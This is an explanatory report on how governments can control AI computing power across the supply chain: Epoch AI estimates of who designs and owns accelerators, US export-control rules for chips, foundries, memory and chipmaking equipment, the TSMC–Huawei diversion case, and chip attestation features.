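# Government control over AI computing power beyond Nvidia

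## AI computing power and the layers it passes through

Modern AI systems run on accelerators, chips designed to do the arithmetic of AI models by carrying out enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. The processing power they supply for training and running models is called compute. A government that wants a say in who develops powerful AI has reason to look at compute, because it comes from physical machines that only a few companies make and that use a great deal of electricity. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China since October 2022. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has revised these restrictions several times.

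Public argument over these controls mostly concerns Nvidia, the California company that designs the best-known accelerators, including the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. But Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design accelerators. Together they supplied more than a third of the computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, according to estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. What do rules written around Nvidia's products miss, and where else could governments apply controls?

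The American rules define chips by performance rather than brand, so on paper they have few gaps. But they suit Nvidia's business of selling chips to other companies, many of them abroad, because an export licence controls goods that cross a border. Google orders its chips from a factory in Taiwan, puts most of them in its own data centres and rents them out to customers who never handle the hardware. Export licences may therefore do little to control companies that rent out computing power instead of selling chips.

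### From the factory to a rented hour

Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), is a good example of the whole route through these layers because Nvidia is not involved in designing, making or selling it.

AI computing power starts with the machines that make chips. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints circuits onto silicon discs layer by layer. The finest layers require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. American and Japanese firms, including Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers. In December 2024 BIS placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool, according to Cleary Trade Watch, a publication by lawyers at the firm Cleary Gottlieb.

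Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders, so Google in effect buys its own chip from Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) names Taiwan's MediaTek as another design partner for the Ironwood TPU. TSMC, also in Taiwan, manufactures the chips. It also makes most of Nvidia's processors and supplies Nvidia's other rivals. If TSMC refused to make their chips, both Google and Nvidia would therefore be hurt, even though their chips differ.

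Ironwood needs fast memory to keep its processor from sitting idle. It carries 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it more than seven terabytes a second. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of the world's HBM. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into a single unit. TSMC also does this step for most accelerators, using a process it calls CoWoS.

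When a finished chip starts up, it runs firmware, low-level code on the device that governs its basic functions. The chip's designer writes this code and signs it cryptographically. Google does this for its TPUs, and Nvidia for its graphics processing units (GPUs). A government that wanted a chip to check its own location or the validity of a licence would therefore have to approach the designer. Above the firmware is the software that turns a programmer's model into instructions for the hardware. Nvidia has CUDA, AMD has ROCm, and Google has a compiler called XLA. AMD says that its tools and Nvidia's "are not directly interchangeable", which helps explain why customers seldom switch quickly.

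The chips go into servers, and the servers go into data centres. Google wires its Ironwood chips together in pods of up to 9,216. Nvidia's chips take a longer path, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of the servers that contain them. A 2023 estimate cited by Epoch AI put Nvidia's own complete H100 servers at only 20% of its data-centre revenue. Every handover along that path produces an invoice and a named buyer, but also creates an opportunity to divert chips. TPUs pass from Broadcom to Google, which does not resell most of them. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* reports that Google has begun to sell some outright to customers.

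The data centre itself is hard to hide. It typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because cooling, networking and the rest of the building also need electricity.

At the last step, a customer opens an account with a cloud operator, rents chips for a number of hours, and sends work to them over a network. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leases TPUs from Google in this way. No hardware moves, and the customer may be in a different country from the chips.

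### Who designs the compute and who owns it

Epoch AI's estimates for April to June 2026 divide the quarter's new computing power as follows.

| Designer | Share of computing power shipped | How Epoch AI estimates the number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62.5% | Revenue from AI chips, divided by estimated prices |
| Google | 25.4% | Google's spending at Broadcom, divided by a price worked out from production cost and profit margin |
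| Amazon | 4.6% | A volume figure from Amazon, plus evidence from large data centres and analysts |
| AMD | 4.1% | Revenue, divided by estimated prices |
| Huawei | 3.2% | Analysts' estimates of volume |

These shares cover one quarter's shipments. The existing stock of chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, which gives about 2.3 for an Ironwood. Google's TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of a world total of around 20 million. That is just under a fifth, compared with a one-quarter share of new shipments a few months later. Nvidia's installed capacity had reached 18.3 million H100-equivalents by the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from Bloomberg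 Economics and Epoch AI in Business Today's *Nvidia after Jensen Huang*.

Google's share may have risen considerably since then. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. No matching figure is available yet for the other vendors, but You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the other vendors kept to that pace in the third quarter, TPUs made up roughly a third of the new capacity.

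For a government that cares about what the chips can do, shares of computing power are a better guide than other measures, which give Nvidia a larger share. The New York Times has estimated that Nvidia makes about 90% of the chips in big AI projects, which would suggest that a policy covering only Nvidia is nearly complete. Nvidia also leads in revenue, with $89 billion from data centres in its latest reported quarter, against $16.7 billion from AI chips at Broadcom and $8.5 billion from AMD's whole data-centre business. But revenue overstates Nvidia's share of computing power, because Nvidia charges outside customers a large margin, while Google pays Broadcom something closer to the cost of production and so gets more computing power per dollar.

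Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than chip design. The five largest hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres worldwide) are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all of them American. On Epoch AI's figures, they held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held roughly a quarter, and Chinese companies together held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. That leaves about a quarter of the world's compute with other owners, and Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown by owner for most of that share.

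The owners and users of compute are also different groups. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud companies. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Google keeps for its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Only the cloud operator's own records, and not even a perfect register of chip sales, would narrow that range.

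### How good the numbers are

No government publishes a count of accelerators, and most vendors do not disclose one. Outsiders have to estimate the totals from company accounts, and Epoch AI says that the upper bound of most of its 90% confidence intervals is about twice the lower bound.

Nvidia's chip sales are the easiest to estimate, because the company reports revenue from computing hardware separately, its executives say which products are selling, and analysts follow its prices closely. Epoch AI's model estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100-class chips and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the totals at 4 million and 3 million respectively. The model's Blackwell estimate is around 15% below Huang's figure, which is a tolerable error for most purposes.

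For the other vendors the revisions have been much larger. According to its changelog, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed volumes. Two months earlier it had raised its estimate of the computing power in Google's TPUs by 36%, mainly because experts advised that Google had moved to newer generations faster than Epoch had assumed. The estimated number of TPUs hardly changed. Estimates are therefore weakest for chips whose designers also own them and don't need to describe them to buyers.

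Another problem with the H100-equivalent is that it is based on theoretical peak speed, while a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory, its links to other chips and its software. Epoch AI has built a second index for one increasingly common kind of work, running AI agents that handle many long tasks at once. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity on this index grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A Russian-language account of the same work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide half of the world's peak computing power but about 73% of its capacity for agents. But when Epoch AI tested the index against a real model, the actual throughput of one Blackwell system was about half of what the index predicted. Even so, a gap of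 23 percentage points between two reasonable measures of the same chips matters when a legal threshold relies on one of them.

### What an export licence covers

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient in another country for a stated use. American law requires one only for certain combinations of item, destination and recipient. What matters most is the item's place on a control list, where each entry has a code. The important codes for accelerators are 3A090, which covers the chips, and 4A090, which covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain them. Without 4A090, an exporter could avoid the chip controls by shipping the chip inside a server.

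Neither code mentions a company. Paragraph 3A090.a classifies chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying by eight gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. With 16-bit numbers the H100 runs at half that speed, but each operation counts for twice as much, so the TPP stays the same. The multiplication is there so that a vendor cannot lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed for longer numbers.

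A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also covered if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This second test is meant to stop buyers from using many small, efficient chips in place of a few big ones. A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Cleary Trade Watch, BIS set the HBM threshold so low that every stack in production at the time exceeded it. Licence keys that unlock hardware or software have the same classification as the product they unlock.

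Thresholds give vendors a reason to design products that fall just below them, as Nvidia did for China. The first rule, of October 2022, was based on both a chip's speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting chips as the A800 and H800, which brought in about a fifth of its AI chip revenue until BIS revised the rule to cover them in October 2023. Nvidia then produced the H20, a much weaker chip that met the new limits and accounted for about 13% of revenue until the government stopped its sale in April 2025. Although the text of the rules is vendor-neutral, each revision responded to a product that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

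Exporting a chip over the threshold requires permission from BIS, which BIS can grant. In April 2026 Epoch AI described Nvidia as preparing to export the H200, which has the H100's speed and more memory, to China. Permission does not guarantee sales, and Nvidia assumed no data-centre chip revenue from China in its sales forecast later that year.

Ironwood is made in Taiwan, but American law can still apply to it. Under the foreign direct product rules, an item made abroad falls under US export controls if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Almost every advanced foundry uses American equipment. In one of these rules, BIS tells companies to presume that at least one such American tool was used to make any chip. The legal claim is very broad, but its force depends on whether foreign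 companies fear American penalties or need American supplies.

The destinations that require a licence have changed more than the definition of the chips. The earlier version of the rule named groups of countries, including China. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips worldwide. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind that extension and would not enforce it in the meantime.

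A licence requirement applies when a chip leaves one country for another, or changes hands within a country that the rule names. It applies even if Google sends its own TPUs to its own building in such a country. But it does not cover a customer in Shanghai who rents a chip in Singapore, because the customer has imported nothing. This gap led to the United States rule of November 2026 on remote access.

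### Five tests for a point of control

The idea that governments could steer AI through its hardware is older than these market figures. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argued that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and a lot of power. It is excludable because a supplier can withhold a physical chip, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and compare their specifications. Their fourth reason was that a handful of companies, sometimes only one, dominate the key steps of the supply chain.

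That argument treats compute as one thing, but a government choosing where to intervene has to compare its layers. It helps to ask five questions about each layer.

1. Few suppliers: how many companies would have to comply? For extreme-ultraviolet lithography the answer is one. For server resellers it runs to a great many.
2. Visibility: what can those companies, or an inspector, observe? TSMC knows how many wafers it has processed for Broadcom. It does not know who will train what on the finished chips.
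3. Ability to refuse: can someone withhold the thing, or stop its use later? A memory maker can decline an order but has no hold over a stack that it has already delivered.
4. Legal reach: does the government have jurisdiction over the company, or some practical means of pressing it? Washington has both over Google, neither in any useful degree over Huawei, and something in between over TSMC.
5. Lack of substitutes: if the answer is no, where else can the buyer go?

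Few suppliers, visibility and the ability to refuse come more or less directly from Heim and colleagues. Legal reach and substitutes need separate treatment because the chain crosses several jurisdictions and China now has its own accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that by April 2026 Huawei was supplying more of China's AI compute than Nvidia, measured by rated speed.

The 2024 argument has held up unevenly. Excludability looks sound, and China's small share of the world's compute is consistent with it, though other causes may have contributed. Detectability is weaker than it seemed for anything smaller than a giant data centre. The researchers Grunewald and Fist estimate that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips reached China in 2024 in breach of the controls. Epoch AI cites this figure, which has a wide margin of error, in its account of chip ownership. That is a small number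 compared with the 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, but it is enough hardware for a serious AI developer. Quantifiability holds for counting chips, but the dispute over whether to judge them by peak speed or by performance on agents shows that their capability is harder to measure.

Heim and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the amount of compute needed for any given ability, so a control on large clusters covers the leading models but gradually stops covering less advanced ones. Some specialised systems never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4. Heim and colleagues also warned that close monitoring of compute could expose private data and give officials or companies power that they might abuse. These risks fall mostly on the layers nearest the user,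 where an operator's records concern customers and their work.

A government could learn most and act fastest at the layers closest to the end user. ASML has no rival in its most advanced chipmaking machines, but it cannot tell what will run years later on the chips they help to make. A cloud operator can see which customer is using ten thousand accelerators and close the account within hours, though the customer can then try another operator.

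## Factories, memory and design services that rival chips share

Controls at the start of the supply chain need the cooperation of far fewer companies, although those companies know little about how anyone will use a chip. Google's Ironwood, Amazon's Trainium3 and Microsoft's Maia 200 are rival products that run different software. However, all three use 3-nanometre manufacturing and HBM3E high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes chips for all three companies, according to Tom's Hardware. A rule that TSMC follows therefore affects all three companies.

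The rivals also depend on TSMC for packaging. Broadcom's newest packaging design uses one TSMC process to stack dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and another, CoWoS, to place them beside up to 12 stacks of HBM. The package can hold more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon, compared with roughly 2,500 in a conventional one. A cloud provider that switches from Nvidia to its own chip still needs the kind of packaging line that Nvidia uses. It also depends on the same three memory makers and, through the foundry, on ASML.

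Cloud providers also use some of the same companies to turn their plans into chips that a factory can make. Marvell, an American chip company, has worked with Amazon on Trainium and with Microsoft on Maia. Broadcom's confirmed customers include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Fujitsu and the Chinese company ByteDance. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware put the two firms' combined share of the market for co-designing custom AI chips at about 95%.

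Broadcom and Marvell could often tell a government how fast a chip will be when a foundry can't, because they have worked on its circuits, while the foundry receives a layout to print. Both companies are American, so US law applies to them directly. But Nvidia, AMD and Huawei do this design work in-house, so design services are a useful point of control only for chips designed by cloud companies. That work may not stay concentrated in Broadcom and Marvell, as Google has already taken on MediaTek as another partner.

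### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

The chip foundry TSMC had limited knowledge of what it was making, which became a serious problem in 2024. The United States had imposed a strict export ban on Huawei in 2020, but in October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on China (2026), described the case in a letter to BIS in August 2026. The orders came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that he calls a front company for Huawei. Sophgo presented the chips as its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, Moolenaar writes that TSMC produced roughly $500 million of wafers for Sophgo, and that Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024. If there were at least two million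 dies, each cost no more than about $250.

TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion, twice the value of the orders, and has cut ties with other customers over similar concerns. But almost two years after the discovery, Moolenaar still described the penalty as potential, and a fine would not recover the dies.

BIS had already tried to help foundries catch such orders by telling them in October 2023 to investigate any product that combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained why this was not enough. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still exceed the legal performance threshold. A customer can also order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Even when the foundry packages the chip itself, its contract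 may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file anyway.

BIS therefore looked for facts that a customer could not easily misstate. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is running. It can also estimate the number of transistors in the finished product, if necessary with help from the company that packages it.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

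The resulting regulation, usually called the foundry due diligence rule, shifts the burden of proof to foundries and to outsourced assembly and test companies, which package and test chips for others. They must presume that any logic chip they export is a data-centre accelerator under 3A090.a if it is made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer, or if it has non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. Unless a company can overcome this presumption, it needs a licence to ship the chip anywhere in the world.

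Taken literally, this covers the processors in most recent phones and laptops, because 16- and 14-nanometre manufacturing dates from the middle of the 2010s. So the rule depends heavily on its exemptions. The presumption falls away in any of these cases:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as authorised.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package is below the transistor limit.
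- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. Microsoft's Maia 200 has more than 140 billion transistors, far above all of these limits.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors in a package by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results for all the dies. A designer can't lower the estimate by leaving part of the chip empty or by claiming that most of its transistors do something harmless.

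An approved designer is a company that the US government has vetted and put on a published list. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. When a company applies to join, a committee of officials from several agencies considers its compliance record, its relationships with other companies and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies are not eligible if they or their ultimate parent are based in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country, a group that includes China and that BIS calls Country Group D:5.

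An authorised designer has not passed this vetting, but it must be headquartered in a place that BIS considers lower-risk, either Taiwan or a country in groups A:1 or A:5, which are made up largely of American allies. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also give the foundry information to pass on to BIS every quarter, including the names and quantities of the controlled chips it buys. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about the customer, covering points such as whether anyone appears to be overpaying and whether the stated destination is only a freight forwarder.

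BIS meant authorised status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, designers were to keep the status only if they applied for approval, and then for no more than 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026, partly to give officials more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers.

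Either status allows the foundry to accept the designer's own classification, but does not exempt a powerful chip from export controls. An Nvidia accelerator with three times the permitted performance is still a 3A090.a chip, whoever classifies it. The dies for such chips usually have to cross borders to reach packaging plants and server factories. A licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets companies ship them to private firms for development, production or storage, provided that neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent is based in a D:5 country or Macau. For 3A090.a chips, the foundry rule restricted the exception to those from approved or authorised designers.

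### What changed in November 2026

The foundry rule had an uncertain legal basis for much of its existence, because the worldwide licence requirement behind it first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025. Moolenaar warned in his letter that a foundry might conclude it could again ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. He said that, to his knowledge, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule. He suggested that BIS could formally rescind the framework and write a separate licence requirement for foundries.

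BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, does much the same. It mostly concerns rented computing power, but it also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and changes the rules for foundries and packagers in two ways.

More generally, advanced chips that fall under 3A090.a now need a licence, whatever their destination, if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points to Israel as a country whose chip designers face immediate disruption. They can't become authorised because Israel is not in the qualifying country groups, so they need full approval or their foundry needs a licence. Amazon's accelerators come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli design house it bought in 2015. Amazon is on the approved list, which presumably protects its own team, but an independent Israeli start-up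 has to apply.

According to the National Law Review (2026), the other change stops foundries and packagers from using the transistor-count exemptions if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. The same applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. These designers can now rely only on approved or authorised status.

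The change will affect small designers most. The Korean trade reporter 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes them as the main users of the transistor-count exemptions, because they had not obtained approval. Six of the 24 packaging companies on BIS's list are Korean, including Samsung, and they may lose work. 이 explains that the change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia, splitting a large AI chip into pieces that each stay below the limit, and having a foundry in Korea or Taiwan make them.

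### An unknown customer with a large order

Suppose, in round numbers, that a little-known company in Singapore asks TSMC for a die of 600 square millimetres, on a process that fits 100 million transistors into each square millimetre. The process is finer than 16 nanometres, so TSMC must presume that the chip is controlled. BIS has not approved the company, and Singapore is not among the places whose designers can be authorised. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC would then check the transistor count. This is 600 times 100 million, or 60 billion, which is twice the limit, so TSMC would need a licence.

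The company could then submit a new design that replaces the big die with three dies of 200 square millimetres, each with 20 billion transistors. In a single package, they would still total 60 billion. But if an approved packager sealed them separately, it could truthfully attest to 20 billion for each, and the foundry rule would not require a licence. The buyer could mount the three chips side by side on a circuit board. They would exchange data more slowly than if they shared a package, which is a real drawback for AI work, though not necessarily a prohibitive one.

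The table shows how the foundry rule treats one of these smaller chips before and after the November change, assuming TSMC makes it and an approved packager attests to the count.

| Designer | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese company with no parent elsewhere | No licence | No licence |
| Singaporean company | No licence | Licence, unless BIS approves the company |
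| Taiwanese company with an ultimate parent in Shanghai | No licence | Licence, and BIS cannot approve the company |

Other controls may still apply, for instance if the Shanghai parent is on a US blacklist. In the last two rows, though, the designer's location and ownership are what matter, and an accurate count no longer helps.

This makes it harder for a company to repeat what Sophgo did. Until 2025, such a company could misdescribe its chip. Now it would do better to conceal its owner and present itself as an independent Taiwanese firm, because foundries are good at measuring silicon but have no special expertise in tracing shareholders through several countries. If BIS keeps to the December deadline, its officials will gradually take over the ownership checks from foundries, since every authorised designer will have to apply for approval.

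### Memory as a separate control

The foundry rule has little effect on a processor made inside China, but controls on high-bandwidth memory can still hamper such a chip.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought HBM under control in December 2024. Before then, the controls covered finished accelerators but not loose stacks of memory, so a Chinese company could buy the stacks abroad and package them with processors from another source. The threshold in 3A090.c is a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of stack area, which is low enough that a memory maker could not avoid the rule by supplying an older product. The control applies regardless of which brand of accelerator the memory is for.

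Keeping foreign memory out would achieve less if China could make its own, so BIS also restricts supplies to factories that produce advanced memory chips. BIS has found it difficult to define "advanced". In 2022 it used the name of a manufacturing generation, 18 nanometres. In December 2024 it switched to physical measurements taken from an industry roadmap, and counted memory as advanced if its cells were smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS then found that the roadmap described theoretical chips, and that some of the memory it wanted to cover did not meet these thresholds.

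Six weeks later, in the same document as the foundry rule, BIS loosened the thresholds to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits so that they covered more chips. It also added a test that counts a memory die as advanced if it has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect the layers of a memory stack. The test makes sense because a factory could build a stack from fairly old memory cells, but the dies would still need the wires.

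Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule does not extend its limits on rented computing power to standalone HBM. Memory computes nothing by itself, so only its sale is worth controlling. The rule therefore also does not cover stacks that Chinese buyers acquired before December 2024.

### Chipmaking machines and the Match Act

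Equipment controls take the longest to have an effect. They limit how many accelerators a country can make for itself in later years, but they don't affect accelerators that already exist.

Chinese factories can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so they print advanced chips with older deep-ultraviolet ones. Repeated exposures can produce finer patterns than these machines were designed to print, but the exposures have to line up almost perfectly, so upgrades that improve alignment are valuable. In January 2025 BIS added controls on equipment, software and technology that let a deep-ultraviolet machine print smaller details or improve its alignment.

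The January version also broadened the set of factories to which certain foreign-made equipment can't be shipped without a licence. A month earlier, BIS had named 16 organisations that it suspected of supporting advanced chip production in China. The control now extends to any facility that makes advanced logic or memory chips, if the exporter knows what the facility does, so a chipmaker can no longer avoid it by opening a plant under a new name.

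These rules depend on Dutch and Japanese companies obeying American law, or on their governments passing similar rules. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would further restrict the tools that companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may sell to China. US officials would first have a period to negotiate with the main allied governments. After that, the law would direct the administration to impose the controls on foreign companies itself.

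The main late change concerned maintenance. An earlier version would have stopped companies like ASML from sending staff to service restricted machines already in Chinese factories. In the current version they would need US permission, according to the journalist Eastland. This is weaker than a ban, but it would still give Washington unusual influence. Most suppliers in this part of the chain lose control of a product when they deliver it, but a lithography machine needs regular servicing by its maker, so refusing service can reduce a factory's output long after the sale.

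The bill is close to becoming law. In early December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip sales and chip tracking. Eastland's anonymous sources said that House and Senate leaders had already approved, and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

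The allies have a financial reason to resist. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. If the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to matching controls, the machines would be hard to replace. If Washington acted alone, foreign toolmakers would have an incentive to remove American parts and technology from their products, which over time would weaken the legal basis for the controls. The bill's negotiating period may therefore matter more than the powers that follow it.

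### After the chip leaves the factory

Foundry controls apply to more vendors than any rule about a particular product could. BIS can also suspend or revoke a designer's approval. If the designer is outside the places that qualify for authorised status, TSMC would then have to presume that every advanced chip the designer ordered was controlled. The presumption covers phone processors as well as accelerators, so BIS could hardly use this power against a large company without disrupting much ordinary trade. The power is more credible as a threat against small or suspicious designers than as a way to regulate Google or Nvidia.

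The rule also gives the US government less information than it could. TSMC could report how many accelerators it makes for each major designer, which would replace many of the estimates that outsiders now rely on. But the quarterly reports of products and quantities cover only authorised designers, and a foundry no longer has to include a company's chips once BIS approves that company. The largest designers were all on the first approved list, so the reports leave out most of the world's new AI compute. Extending them to approved designers would require information from only a handful of foundries. The reports would not show where the chips went next, but officials could check sales records and data-centre inventories against the total.

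Foundry reports could not show how a chip is used once it is running. For example, an approved designer may build an accelerator for recommending videos, and a cloud customer may later rent it to train a model that worries a government.

China's own factories are the foundry rule's greater long-term weakness. The United States claims legal authority over chips made there with American tools, but a Chinese foundry that already works for Huawei has little reason to apply for a licence. As Chinese production grows, including Huawei's, more compute falls outside TSMC's compliance system. Tighter foundry rules may speed this up by sending designers that can't order from TSMC to Chinese plants. The foundry rule's continued usefulness against China therefore depends largely on the controls on memory and chipmaking machines, and on whether the allied governments whose companies make those products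 are willing to keep the controls.

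## Identity, location and licence checks built into chips

A foundry's records don't track chips after they leave the factory, which is when smuggling happens. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors. An inspection at that point would have found every chip in place, but the chips then went to China.

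If chips could prove their identity and location, officials could repeat the check every day at little cost, which would make this trick harder. If chips also needed a licence to run, officials could stop them as well as find them. Many accelerators can already prove their identity, and researchers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100. Accelerators that will not run without a government licence are still a proposal.

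### How a chip proves its identity

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and the code it runs, and an outside party checks the statement. The chip signs with a private key, and anyone who has the mathematically linked public key can confirm the signature but cannot forge one.

The process starts at manufacture, when each chip gets its own private key and the designer issues a certificate for the matching public key. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, said in an interview for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) that the private key in Nvidia's chips is on the silicon die. The key belongs to the chip's root of trust, a small protected circuit that also checks the firmware.

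At start-up, a feature called Secure Boot ensures that a chip runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Many devices also have rollback protection, which *Part II* of a study of hardware guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes as a version number in secure memory. The chip rejects older firmware, so an owner can't go back to a version with a known flaw. As it loads its code and settings, the chip also computes a digital fingerprint of them, called a measurement. Changing a single character of the firmware would produce a different measurement.

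An outside verifier can request a report by sending the chip a random number, which the chip signs together with its measurements. The random number prevents an operator from reusing an old report. The verifier then traces the certificate back to the manufacturer and compares the measurements with those that genuine firmware should produce.

If everything matches, the check confirms that the response came from a genuine chip running approved firmware. It doesn't show where the chip is, or whether the chip is being used to train a dangerous model or to recommend videos.

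According to Nvidia, owners and operators of its data-centre chips can check them through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service. The customer installs a small program on each server. The program collects signed measurements from the chips and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware. The service returns a pass or a fail, and customers can run the check daily or on demand.

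Nvidia designs the chip, certifies its key, supplies the reference values and runs the verifier, so a government that acted on the result would be trusting Nvidia at every stage. It could reduce that dependence by running its own verifier, but it would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

### What different vendors' chips can attest

Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but supports attestation only on the last two, which are newer. This is probably a limit of the service rather than the chips, since the H100, a Hopper chip, can also prove its identity cryptographically. The location demonstration relied on that ability.

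CNAS lists AMD with Apple, Intel and Nvidia as companies whose chips have many of the features that a government would need for restriction and verification. AMD's server processors can sign a report about a customer's virtual machine, a software environment that behaves like a separate computer. AMD certifies the signing key, so the customer can check the report without relying on the cloud operator. But the report comes from the server's general-purpose processor and doesn't identify the AMD accelerators plugged into it.

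Amazon and Microsoft also offer attestation at the server or virtual machine level. Amazon's Nitro system signs statements about the software in a customer's virtual machine, under certificates that Amazon issues. Microsoft runs a service that checks reports from Intel and AMD processors for its Azure cloud customers. These checks let customers confirm that nobody has altered the environment their work runs in. A government couldn't learn from these checks alone which Trainium or Maia accelerators did the work.

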